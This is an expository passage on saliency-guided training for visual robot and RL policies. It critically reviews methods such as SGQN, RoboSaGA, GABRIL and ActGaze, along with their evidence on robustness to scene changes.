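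Starting this search from the failed scene is better than starting from the training scene. Here, adding one change at a time to the training scene lowers performance by only 5 or 10 points, which could make both features seem harmless. Removing one change at a time from the failed scene recovers at least 50 points.

The engineer should also test a few regions that the map leaves dark, especially any object the task depends on, because the CoinRun agents failed by running past the coin. The end wall, which was bright on the map, was still a reasonable place to start, and the test with a passable wall ruled it out as the agent's goal.

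## Whether training on a policy's own saliency improves robustness

An engineer who finds that a new tablecloth broke a robot policy can try to repair the policy by collecting demonstrations on many tablecloths. Another option is saliency-guided training, which uses a saliency map or another map of important regions to shape what the policy learns. The version that needs the least labor takes the map from the policy itself, so nobody has to mark the important objects by hand.

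Training on a policy's own saliency may improve robustness by reducing the policy's dependence on irrelevant features, which ordinary training can leave in place. Song and colleagues proved that, in a one-step problem, gradient descent never removes the part of a policy that depends on such features. If a saliency map can identify the pixels that matter, an extra training objective can penalise dependence on all the others.

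The danger is that a policy's own map shows at best what the policy uses, which may not be what it ought to use. An invented example shows how the same objective can help or harm. Let $t$ be a signal from the toy and $c$ a signal from the old tablecloth. Both are 1 in every training image, the correct value estimate is also 1, and the network computes

$$Q = w_t\, t + w_c\, c$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data. We can add a loss that masks out the feature with the smaller weight and penalises the resulting change in $Q$. If the network starts with $w_t = 0.4$ and $w_c = 0.6$, the mask removes the toy and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.6. Gradient descent gets rid of that drop by moving all the weight onto the cloth. Before this training, a new cloth, for which $c = 0$, would have lowered the estimate to 0.4, but now it lowers it to 0. If the toy had started with the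 larger weight, the same loss would have moved all the weight onto the toy, and the estimate would have stayed at 1 with the new cloth.

So the loss strengthens whichever feature the policy already relies on most. Policies tend to take a shortcut when the spurious feature is easier to learn, and in those cases the spurious feature is likely to be the one strengthened. Something else, such as more varied training images, has to make the policy rely more on the right feature before the loss can reinforce it.

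### Saliency-guided Q-networks

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind called SGQN. They added it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous movements, whose critic estimates $Q(s,a)$. SGQN adds four operations to training:

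1. Make a guided backpropagation map of $Q(s,a)$ for a training image $s$.
2. Turn the map into a binary mask $M$, which is 1 for the highest-scoring 5% of pixel values and 0 for the rest. Two tasks with small moving objects use 2%.
3. Black out everything outside the mask, and penalise the critic if its estimate changes.
4. At every second step, blend the image with a random photograph and train the network to predict $M$ from the result.

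The penalty in the third operation is the consistency loss:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M,\, a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The critic minimises $L_Q + \lambda L_C$, where $L_Q$ is its usual error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The fourth operation trains the encoder, the lower part of the network that turns the image into features, with

$$L_{SL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(\hat{M}(\tau(s), a),\, M\big)\Big]$$

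Here $\tau(s)$ is the blended image, $\hat{M}$ is the predicted mask, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which grows as the prediction departs from the mask. To keep this loss low, the encoder must retain the locations of the important pixels, whichever photograph is blended over them.

Bertoin and colleagues describe the two losses as forming a virtuous circle, in which the consistency loss sharpens the maps, sharper maps give the encoder better targets, and better features lead to better maps. In the tablecloth example, though, the same process could reinforce the encoder's focus on the cloth. If the mask marks the cloth, the encoder learns to detect the cloth even through an overlaid photograph.

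Bertoin and colleagues consider what happens if the first maps are wrong. An untrained network's map is close to random, so its mask keeps pixels scattered across the whole image. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the masked image still contains enough to estimate the value, and $L_Q$ keeps pushing the estimate towards the right value. This is a good argument that poor early maps will not stop the agent from learning its task, but it does not show that the maps will settle on the right features, because a critic that relies entirely on the cloth can also have zero training error. Bertoin and colleagues also note that many value functions fit the training images but few of them generalise.

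Using guided backpropagation adds another uncertainty, since its maps can look nearly the same when the network's weights are random. This might even help in a scene with one moving figure against a plain background, where a map that merely outlines objects would still be a useful mask. The training would then work because the mask acts like an object detector, which has little to do with what the policy relies on.

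### How much of SGQN's gain comes from augmentation

Augmentation alters the training images, for instance by cropping them or blending them with photographs, so that the network learns to tolerate such changes without needing a saliency map. Bertoin and colleagues compared SGQN with two strong augmentation methods, which also blend in photographs. SODA trains the encoder to produce similar features for an image and its altered copy. SVEA trains the critic to give both images the same value.

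The benchmark has five simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The agents trained for 500,000 steps against a fixed background. The easier test replaces the background with video, and the harder one also replaces the ground and removes the shadows. These are average scores out of 1,000:

| Method | Training scene | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 543 | 321 | 126 |
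| SAC with the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |
| SODA | – | 836 | 430 |
| SVEA | – | 836 | 468 |
| SVEA and SODA together | – | 801 | 401 |

SGQN agents also learned the original tasks much better than SAC agents, which accounts for some of the difference in test scores. But they kept 80% of their training score in the harder test, compared with 23% for SAC, so they were more robust too.

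In the easier test, SVEA, which uses augmentation without using saliency, gains 515 points over SAC, and SGQN gains 585. SVEA therefore achieves 88% of SGQN's improvement. In the harder test it achieves 55% (342 of 621 points). These percentages compare whole methods, so they do not measure exactly how much augmentation contributes to SGQN's improvement.

The ablations give more direct evidence. The consistency loss alone, which uses no photographs, nearly triples SAC's score in the harder test. Mask prediction alone, which uses both saliency and photographs, scores slightly below SODA in both tests. SODA's targets were therefore at least as good and needed no saliency map, though Bertoin and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that saliency maps make good training targets. The large gain in the harder test appears only when the two losses are used together. Combining SODA and SVEA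 produced no such gain, so adding a second objective does not by itself explain it.

The harder test is also relevant to the worry about reinforced shortcuts. A shadow moves with the figure that casts it, so an agent could use the shadow in place of the body. SGQN's advantage was largest when the shadows disappeared, which suggests that its masks had not focused on them. The original background never changed in training, so it gave no information about the right action. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can ignore a distraction, but provides much less evidence about backgrounds that correlate with the right action in training.

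The masks also depended partly on human judgement. Bertoin and colleagues chose how many pixels to keep after a quick look at the maps for different thresholds, and a person looking at a map of a pole on a cart knows that the pole and cart matter. Keeping 5% of the pixels instead of 2% lowered the cart-and-pole score in the harder test from 569 to 457. It made almost no difference in the other task where they tried this, catching a ball in a cup.

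Bertoin and colleagues also tested two tasks with a simulated robot arm, changing the colours and textures of the table and background. In the first task, the arm reaches for a red disc. SGQN's average return fell only from 31.8 in training to 24.9 in three new scenes, while SVEA's fell from 32.2 to −6.1 and SODA's from 31.8 to −39.9. In the second task, the arm puts a peg in a box. SGQN scored 183.9 in training and 110.7 and 154.6 in two of the new scenes, but −72.0 in the third, the lowest score of the four methods. SODA scored 16.9 there. Bertoin and colleagues suggest that the third scene's colours and textures are especially difficult, but this does not explain why SGQN did worse there than methods without saliency. A policy that depended on some detail of the original table would behave this way, but they did not test for that.

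None of these experiments includes a control with random or shuffled masks. Random masks might provide part of the benefit, because the consistency loss has the same form as augmentation, and Bertoin and colleagues point out that masking an image can count as another way of altering it.

### Later tests of SGQN

An independent comparison, *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), found much more uneven results. It put eight algorithms, including SGQN and SVEA, into one codebase and tested them on driving, indoor navigation, walking robots, robot arms and a dexterous hand. It trained each agent in one fixed setting and tested it in new ones, with five random seeds per task.

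SGQN was ineffective in indoor navigation and lost performance in driving. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the first-person view, which has no central body for a mask to pick out and may contain many objects that matter. That is plausible, and the mask's size may also contribute. A mask covering five per cent of an image can include a lone walking figure, but a driver may need to see the road edge, the lane markings and several cars. Bertoin and colleagues had warned that SGQN might do badly where the value depends on every pixel, though they thought such scenes were unusual.

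With the dexterous hand, SGQN did better than the other algorithms when the camera moved, and nearly all the others stopped working after large changes in the camera's position, angle and field of view. Yuan and colleagues credit the saliency maps with making the agent more aware of the objects' shapes and relative positions. They did not test this explanation by removing the saliency losses, so the result supports SGQN as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of those losses. No algorithm coped well with new road layouts or a different robot arm, and none was best in every test.

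Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SGQN's maps drift away from the relevant regions once the image changes. Bertoin and colleagues had shown example maps from the harder test that stayed on the figure, so the two teams disagree, and both rely partly on a few pictures. The later method, SCPL, applies the consistency loss to altered images as well as original ones:

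$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(\hat{s}_\alpha,a) - Q(s_\alpha,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $s_\alpha$ is the altered image and a hat marks the masked version of each. This addresses a real gap, since SGQN never asks the critic to value an altered image correctly. However, if an altered image makes the critic attend to a distraction, its mask will contain the distraction, and the second term will not object.

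Sun and colleagues report average improvements over earlier methods of 14% on the harder walking-figure benchmark, 39% on robot manipulation and 69% on driving. The driving result suggests that saliency guidance can work with a first-person view. But SCPL also trains the critic directly on altered images, trains the encoder to predict the next features and the reward, and penalises the policy for changing its actions when the image is altered. None of these additions needs a saliency map, so the gains do not show how much the maps contribute.

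### Blending images according to saliency

A different approach leaves the training objective alone and uses saliency to decide how to alter the images. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, use it for robots that learn by imitation. Their newest references date from 2023, so the work is probably older than its 2026 date suggests. The method, RoboSaGA, blends each training image $x$ with an unrelated image $x_0$:

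$$x^* = s \odot x + (1 - s) \odot x_0, \qquad s = \min(g, \lambda)$$

Here $g$ is a FullGrad map scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. A pixel with a saliency of 0.1 keeps 10% of its original value, while the most salient pixels keep 80%. The policy is still trained to reproduce the demonstrated action. The unrelated images are 5,000 photographs and about 1,000 synthetic patterns, such as grids and plain colours.

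Computing a FullGrad map for every image would be slow, so RoboSaGA stores the maps and recomputes them for only a tenth of the images in each training batch. Reusing stored maps cut the processing time per batch from 0.70 to 0.22 seconds without noticeably reducing success. RoboSaGA alters half of the images in each batch, but only after the first ten passes through the data, so that the encoder can first learn something about the task.

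These maps explain the encoder's features, not the robot's movement. The encoder may respond strongly to an object that the rest of the policy ignores, so a bright region in these maps is weaker evidence that the policy relies on it than a bright region in a map that explains the action. This may not matter for augmentation, which only has to preserve what the policy needs.

The same design could protect a spurious feature. If the tablecloth has a saliency of 0.8 and the toy 0.3, the altered images keep most of the cloth and overwrite most of the toy, so the cloth becomes the more dependable clue. The ten epochs on unaltered images increase this risk if the cloth is easier to learn than the toy. Capping saliency at 0.8 reduces this risk a little, because even the most salient regions then vary in appearance.

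Zhuang and colleagues tested three kinds of policy: one that uses only the current images (BC-MLP), one with a memory (BC-RNN), and Diffusion Policy, which forms a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Every policy trained with small random crops. They compared saliency blending with uniform overlay, which mixes every pixel half and half with the unrelated image and so uses no saliency. Their measure is the performance gap:

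$$\text{gap} = P^{\text{training scene}}_{\text{crop only}} - P^{\text{changed scene}}_{\text{method}}$$

where $P$ is the success rate. A smaller gap is better. The simulated results cover four tasks, and the last column shows how much of the improvement over random crops uniform overlay achieves:

| Change | Random crop | Uniform overlay | RoboSaGA | Share achieved by overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
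| New background, simulation | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 87% |
| Distractor objects, simulation | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Average, simulation | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 78% |
| Average, real robot | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 80% |

In simulation, RoboSaGA reduces the gap by 0.46, and uniform overlay reduces it by 0.36 on its own. An engineer with little time could therefore get most of the benefit by blending in random photographs. Using saliency reduces the gap further, and it helps more with distractors than with new backgrounds.

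The real-robot test is very similar to the tablecloth problem. The robot picks up a green toy and puts it in a yellow cup while the team changes the textiles underneath and adds clutter. It succeeded in about 14% of trials with random crops, 67% with uniform overlay and 80% with RoboSaGA, with 120 trials for each method. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the 13-point difference between the last two is about 6 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance, though it could be. All of the trials used this one simple task.

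A further comparison, with BC-MLP on three simulated tasks, shows why a hard mask would be a poor choice. Zhuang and colleagues replaced everything outside the salient regions with the unrelated image and left the salient regions untouched. This worked as well as RoboSaGA against distractors, with a gap of 0.06, compared with 0.31 for uniform overlay. But against new backgrounds the hard mask left a gap of 0.55, compared with 0.21 for uniform overlay and 0.13 for RoboSaGA. A policy that never sees its salient regions altered isn't trained to tolerate changes in them, which is a mild form of the danger described above.

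RoboSaGA's advantage over uniform overlay may come partly from altering most of the image more strongly, not only from finding the right pixels. It overwrites regions of low saliency much more heavily than a half-and-half blend does. The comparison cannot separate these two effects, because Zhuang and colleagues tried only one strength of uniform overlay and ran no control with random or shuffled maps.

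### When the maps look less sensible

In an appendix, Zhuang and colleagues report that BC-MLP's saliency maps matched human expectations better than those of BC-RNN or Diffusion Policy on a simulated task where two arms hand over a hammer. Yet with RoboSaGA, BC-MLP succeeded in only 5% of runs with new backgrounds, compared with 20% for BC-RNN and 58% for Diffusion Policy. If RoboSaGA worked by teaching policies to look at the right objects, one might expect BC-MLP to have been the most robust of the three.

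According to the appendix, no augmentation method improved BC-MLP on this task. The paper's results support that only for backgrounds, since RoboSaGA raised BC-MLP's success under new lighting from 7% to 49%. The policies also differ in skill, as even in the familiar scene BC-MLP succeeded in 46% of runs and Diffusion Policy in 89%. The comparison therefore gives no support for choosing a policy by how sensible its maps look to people, though it doesn't show that such maps are useless.

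An odd map may also just mean that the policy gets the information from another input. While one robot was fitting a nut onto a peg, the front camera's map didn't highlight either object, but the wrist camera's map did. The policies also receive the position of the robot's arm as a separate input, and a map of an image can't show whether they rely on it.

### New rewards and adversarial attacks

Two other methods use a policy's saliency in training, but they were tested for different kinds of robustness. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from recorded experience without rewards. The agents later receive a new reward function, such as one for running instead of walking, and have to act on it without further training.

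Their method, SRCP, keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients of the value estimate. It trains the encoder on two tasks, predicting the next features from the masked image and the action, and predicting the action from the masked image and the next features. The encoder also does both tasks with the full image, and a weight $\beta$ sets how much the masked versions count. On four tasks with a walking figure, the average return was 341 with $\beta = 0$, 439 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 396 with $\beta = 1$. Removing the prediction tasks gave 345, about the same as keeping only the full-image versions, so in this setting the benefit came from the masked versions.

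That is a cleaner test of masking than most, but it still does not show that the masks have to follow saliency, because the ablations compare several weights with zero and do not include random masks. The benefit also varied. Removing the prediction tasks lowered a four-legged robot's score of 485 by 133 points, but lowered a simulated cheetah's score of 602 by only 2. The tests changed the reward and not the look of the scene, so they do not show whether SRCP would help with a new tablecloth.

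Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*, mainly wanted gradient maps that are easier to read. Their method, DIGR, trains a new "student" policy to copy the actions of a finished "teacher". Its other objective, called selective input-gradient regularisation, penalises the student's gradients wherever the teacher's perturbation map is dark:

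$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M^{\text{teacher}}_i \le \lambda\big]\; M^{\text{student}}_i$$

The teacher's map comes from blurring patches, and the student's comes from gradients. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty does not apply to any spurious feature that is bright on the teacher's map, and the other objective trains the student to copy the behaviour associated with that feature.

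The students matched their teachers' performance, and in a small game of fetching a green object, saliency on the empty floor fell from 278 to 0. The students were trained to produce this result, so it is not independent evidence that they rely on better features. The student's map is also unusual. It uses the size of $\sum_a \pi_a\, \partial \pi_a / \partial x_i$, where $\pi_a$ is the probability of action $a$ and $x_i$ is a pixel. This is half the slope of $\sum_a \pi_a^2$, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are. If a policy is evenly split between left and right, the slope is zero at every pixel, even though a slight change to the image could make one action more likely than the other.

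Xing and colleagues then tested the policies against adversarial attacks, which slightly change many pixels in ways chosen to disrupt the agent's actions. The students resisted four types of attack much better than their teachers in the fetching game and a driving simulator. Copying the teacher without the gradient penalty helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from the penalty.

There is a simple reason to expect this. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the largest change in an output $f$ is roughly

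$$\epsilon \sum_i \left\lvert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\rvert$$

Shrinking the gradients of most pixels reduces this sum unless the remaining gradients grow to compensate. Penalising a random selection of pixels might also reduce it, but Xing and colleagues did not run that control. They also did not test the policy in new scenes. A new tablecloth changes the image much more than an attack does, so resistance to attacks is weak evidence of robustness to a new scene.

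### What shuffled maps could reveal

A control for SGQN would change only the location of the mask. One group of agents would train with their own masks, and another with masks that have the same number of pixels in random places. A third could use masks from a simple edge detector, to test whether guided backpropagation contributes more than outlines. If all the groups did equally well in new scenes, the benefit would come from masking in general. For RoboSaGA, the control should rearrange each map's values within the image, which preserves the overall strength of the blending. Using another training image's map would be less informative, because with a fixed camera the arm and the table are in nearly the same place in every image.

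Even if an agent's own maps performed best on a benchmark with an uninformative background, training on them could still reinforce a spurious feature, because such a benchmark hardly tests for that. Researchers could test for it by planting a cue, as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels. For example, they could train a robot on demonstrations in which a red cloth usually means the toy is on the left and a blue cloth usually means it is on the right. Early in training, they would measure how much each policy relies on the cloth by swapping the colours, then continue training with and without saliency guidance. The two-weight example predicts that guidance will help policies that rely mainly on the toy early on and harm those that rely mainly on the cloth. Averaging the results over both groups could hide the harm.

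## Whether training a policy to attend to chosen regions improves robustness

Training on a policy's own saliency map can strengthen a shortcut, so some methods get the map from outside the policy. A person can mark the toy but not the tablecloth, or an eye tracker can record where a demonstrator looks. A program can also blur parts of the image and measure which ones affect the policy's action, though the results still depend on that policy.

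Someone who says that this kind of guidance works could be making any of three claims:

1. The policy performs better with the guidance, especially in changed scenes.
2. The policy's saliency map moves towards the chosen regions.
3. The policy performs better because its map moved, or more exactly because it came to rely on the regions that the map now marks.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an extra loss could improve a policy just by reducing overfitting to its demonstrations. The saliency map might also change without causing the improvement.

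### Penalising the regions marked as irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the basic loss, which they tested on classifiers. A person marks the irrelevant parts of the training images, and the loss penalises the network's gradients there:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2$$

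Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual error, including a small penalty on large weights. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the network's predicted probability for class $k$. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

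With two classes, the gradient inside the brackets equals $(1-2p)\,\nabla(z_1 - z_0)$, where $p$ is the probability of class 1 and $z_1 - z_0$ is the difference between the logits. The penalty is therefore close to full strength on images the network classifies confidently and falls to zero when $p = 1/2$.

The loss can make a network switch from one rule to another that fits the training data equally well. Ross and colleagues made tiny images that a network could classify by checking either whether the four corners had the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Networks always learned the corner rule, but switched to the other rule when the team penalised gradients at the corners. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the data, or 50 if every training batch contained some of them.

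Ross and colleagues also added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. In training, the square's shade indicated the digit, but in testing the shade was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% without the squares. They report that the penalty overcame the problem.

In the two-weight example, where $w_t$ is the weight on the toy and $w_c$ the weight on the old tablecloth, marking the cloth as irrelevant gives the loss

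$$(w_t + w_c - 1)^2 + \lambda w_c^2$$

Its only minimum is at $w_t = 1$ and $w_c = 0$, for any positive $\lambda$. Unlike guidance from the policy's own map, it gives the same result whichever feature has the larger initial weight.

But the penalty can miss a dependence when the value estimate has levelled off. Suppose the estimate is $Q = \min(1, 2c)$, where $c$ is the signal from the old cloth. At $c = 1$ the slope and the penalty are both zero, yet a new cloth with $c = 0$ lowers the estimate from 1 to 0. *Right for Better Reasons* makes the related criticism that input gradients only approximate a network's decision boundary. It proposes constraining influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual training examples.

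The loss also has no effect on anything inside the unmarked region, such as the colour of the toy.

### Human annotation in the image encoder

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) used human judgements to train a policy's image encoder. Annotators click on the parts of a few frames that matter for the task, and a separate network learns from these clicks to predict saliency maps for the remaining frames. Ten annotated frames were enough for each real-robot task. Without the clicks, a general-purpose saliency predictor highlighted the robot arm but missed the drawer handle and the goal.

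The encoder sees a quarter of the patches from an image and its map, and learns to reconstruct the rest. The team then freezes the encoder and trains a policy on its output. In the full version, the policy also receives the predicted map while it runs. These are the average success rates on four simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer:

| Use of the human maps | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
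| In training the encoder only | 57% |
| In training the encoder and while the policy runs | 65% |

The middle row is the cleaner test of whether guidance during training helps, because in the full version the policy receives the map as an input that directly shows where the important objects are. But the middle row's gain is less certain, since each result comes from three training runs and most of the gain comes from one task, opening a faucet, where success rose from 18% to 40%. In the full version, replacing the map with a depth image did not help, so the benefit does not come simply from having another input.

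The tests with changed backgrounds cannot isolate the effect of the human maps. With video backgrounds, the full version averaged 748 points over four simulated control tasks, compared with 534 and 501 for two methods without human maps. But those two methods also used different encoders, and Liang and colleagues did not test their own encoder on these backgrounds without the maps.

On a real robot arm, success rose from 14 to 27 runs out of 40, and two of the four tasks included distractor objects. This supports the claim that human maps improve performance. The study did not measure saliency maps of the trained policies, so it does not show whether training changed their maps.

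### Gaze and causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when an imitator learns to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the expert's action. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light, visible in the recorded images, that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator may learn to brake when the dashboard light is on, and then fail to stop at a red traffic light because the dashboard light is still off.

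Their remedy is to record the expert's gaze and train the imitator's encoder to respond most strongly where the expert looked. They build a mask $g_i$ for each frame from the gaze points in that frame and, more faintly, in the frames before and after it. They also reduce the encoder's last convolutional layer to a single map by averaging the sizes of its responses at each position and applying a softmax. The loss is

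$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \rVert^2$$

where $\psi(o_i)$ is the encoder's response to frame $o_i$, $\phi$ turns it into the single map, and $M$ is the number of pixels. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

The argument for this method assumes that gaze avoids the confounder. Let $s$ be the factors that should determine the action, such as the traffic light, and $t$ the confounding ones, such as the dashboard light. The assumption is

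$$P(g \mid do(s,t)) = P(g \mid do(s,t'))$$

where $do$ means that someone sets these factors deliberately. In words, changing the dashboard light would not change where the driver looks. If one could also recover all of the encoder's features from the gaze map, then the action would depend only on the gaze, and the dashboard light could not affect it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues themselves doubt both conditions. They note that confounders can distract even an expert, and that an encoder needs to hold more information than a gaze map, since knowing where the driver looked does not reveal whether the light was red. In practice, therefore, the features can't be recovered from gaze, and the extra information may include the confounder. The proof gives a reason to use the loss but does not guarantee that it works.

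Tests of the new loss covered 15 Atari games, in normal versions and in confounded ones where the image also displays the previous action. An imitator can score well in training by repeating that action. The new loss improved on ordinary imitation by an average of 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% in the confounded ones. The larger gain in the confounded games is consistent with the loss reducing causal confusion.

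Averaged over the 15 games in their tables, ordinary imitators scored 70% as much in the confounded versions as in the normal versions, while those trained with the gaze loss scored 78% as much. The gaze loss therefore removed only about a quarter of the drop in score.

The previous-action display is also an easy test of the assumption about gaze. According to the paper, the display was added to the training images. If the players could not see it during play, it could not have attracted their gaze, so the assumption holds automatically. A tablecloth is a harder test because a person looking at the toy also sees the cloth around it.

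In a driving simulator, the gaze loss raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, which also had new combinations of weather and lighting. These nearly equal gains suggest that the gaze loss improved the policy overall, not specifically its robustness to change.

### Gaze in vision-language-action models

Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Twenty people operated a robot while watching its camera images on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze during 12,000 demonstrations. The team trained π0.5 with an added loss that compares gaze with attention:

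$$\lambda \sum_j G_j \log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

$G_j$ is the share of the gaze that fell on image patch $j$, and $S_j$ is the share of attention that patch receives from the instruction's words in one late layer. The team ran each of 18 tasks 50 times in familiar scenes and 50 times in scenes with moved objects, altered appearances or new distractors. Average success rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in the familiar scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in the changed ones.

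This is good evidence that training with gaze improves performance in changed scenes. But performance fell by 15.5 points from familiar to changed scenes without gaze, and by 16.5 points with it. An engineer would be right to prefer the policy trained with gaze, but should expect a new scene to lower its performance about as much as it would for a policy trained without gaze.

In an earlier study, *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) used gaze predicted by another network. On three groups of simulated tasks, changed lighting lowered average success from 87.3% to 80.7% without gaze training and from 95.1% to 90.5% with it. Success therefore fell less with gaze training, but failures almost doubled, compared with a rise of about half without it. Which policy is more robust depends on the measure, though the gaze-trained policy succeeded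 more often in both conditions.

### Regions found by testing the policy

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, avoid the need for eye tracking or annotation by using interventions on the image. Their method has three stages:

1. Train π0.5 on demonstrations until its error is low, then freeze it.
2. Mask a whole camera view or blur a small region $S$, and measure how much the error in the predicted action rises. Train a small network, the gaze head, to predict which regions raise it most.
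3. Train the policy further, with a loss that pulls its attention towards the gaze head's map.

The importance of a region is

$$r(S) = L_{\text{action}}(\text{altered image}) - L_{\text{action}}(\text{original image})$$

so a region scores high if the policy needs it to reproduce the demonstration. A tablecloth can meet that description. If the policy learned to find the toy by its contrast with the old cloth, blurring the cloth raises the error, and the later stages direct more attention to it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the gaze head inherits the original policy's biases and that repeating the process may not remove them.

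The method raised the success rate from 77.0% to 91.5% on four tasks that require high precision, such as pushing a 4.6 mm hose into a 5 mm opening, with 200 runs for each policy. But in these tests the team mainly varied the positions of the objects, which it chose at random in ways described in advance.

The evidence from changed scenes is much weaker. When the team scattered extra LEGO pieces around the target in an assembly task, the original policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the refined one in 15. Under a strong lamp, both succeeded in 11. A difference of two runs could easily be due to chance, so the study supports a gain in precision but provides little evidence about robustness.

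### Whether the map moves

Zhu and colleagues provide the best measurement of how training shifts a policy's attention map. In 200 frames per camera view, people drew boxes around the parts that mattered at that moment, such as the hose and the opening. The share of the policy's attention inside the boxes rose from 16.3% to 35.7% with training. The training never used these boxes, so this result is stronger than a check against the gaze head's own maps.

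It still concerns attention weights, which can differ from what the policy relies on, as they did in the STAR experiments. Zhu and colleagues could test whether the refined policy relies more on the boxed regions by repeating their blurring tests on it. If it does, blurring those regions should do more damage than before, relative to blurring other regions.

The other gaze studies show the change only in pictures. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show two driving scenes in which their policy's map marks a bicycle and oncoming cars. Their loss trained this map to resemble gaze, so some resemblance is expected. The map shows where the encoder responds strongly, but later layers may ignore some of those responses. Pani and colleagues show attention concentrating on a rice cooker's button and on a syringe, but they do not report how much it moved on average.

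### Classifiers that improved without better maps

The main evidence against attributing the robustness gains to better saliency maps comes from image classifiers. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected that training a network to use the right regions would improve its maps and its performance on new data together. They tested this under covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the images themselves.

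They used three datasets, each with a confounder whose link to the answer reversed between training and testing:

- In synthetic images, the network had to tell one cross from two. A box in one of the bottom corners gave away the answer in training. The masks marked the crosses.
- In chest X-rays from two hospitals, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital. A circular mask excluded the edges of the image.
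- In another set of chest X-rays, the network had to detect pneumonia. In training, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from the same direction, front or back. Boxes marked the signs of disease.

The team compared ordinary training with five methods that use the masks. Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the marked region. ActDiff shows the classifier both the full and the shuffled image, and penalises differences between its internal features for the two. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those features apart and trains the classifier to fool it. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to pixels outside the region. The fifth method uses the loss from Ross and colleagues.

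They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They measured the maps by their overlap with the mask, from 0 to 1. These are the results for the X-rays, using plain gradient maps:

| Training | Hospital, AUC | Hospital, overlap | Direction, AUC | Direction, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
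| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Several of the methods improved performance, but the classifiers with the best maps did not perform best. On the hospital data, masked training had the highest AUC, although its maps were no better than those from ordinary training. On the pneumonia data, GradMask had the best maps but classified no better than chance, while ActDiff had the highest AUC and slightly worse maps than ordinary training. The quality of maps made by covering parts of the image, instead of using gradients, also did not track performance.

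In the synthetic images, by contrast, better maps accompanied better performance. The box was small and separate from the crosses, much like the hint pixels in the Atari experiments, whereas a hospital or viewing direction can affect the whole X-ray, including the heart and lungs.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. A confounder can lie inside the mask, where these methods don't remove it. A detector learned from patterns inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns elsewhere, so the network's map can stay bright outside the mask even when training has removed the shortcut there.

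Their results do not rule out a link between maps and performance. On the pneumonia data the overlap never exceeded 0.17, so there was little improvement in the maps to compare with the performance gains. The team also note that their datasets were small, had large shifts, and were all medical except for the synthetic images. Where maps failed to track performance, they may have been unfaithful, and the network could have come to rely more on the chosen regions without the maps showing it.

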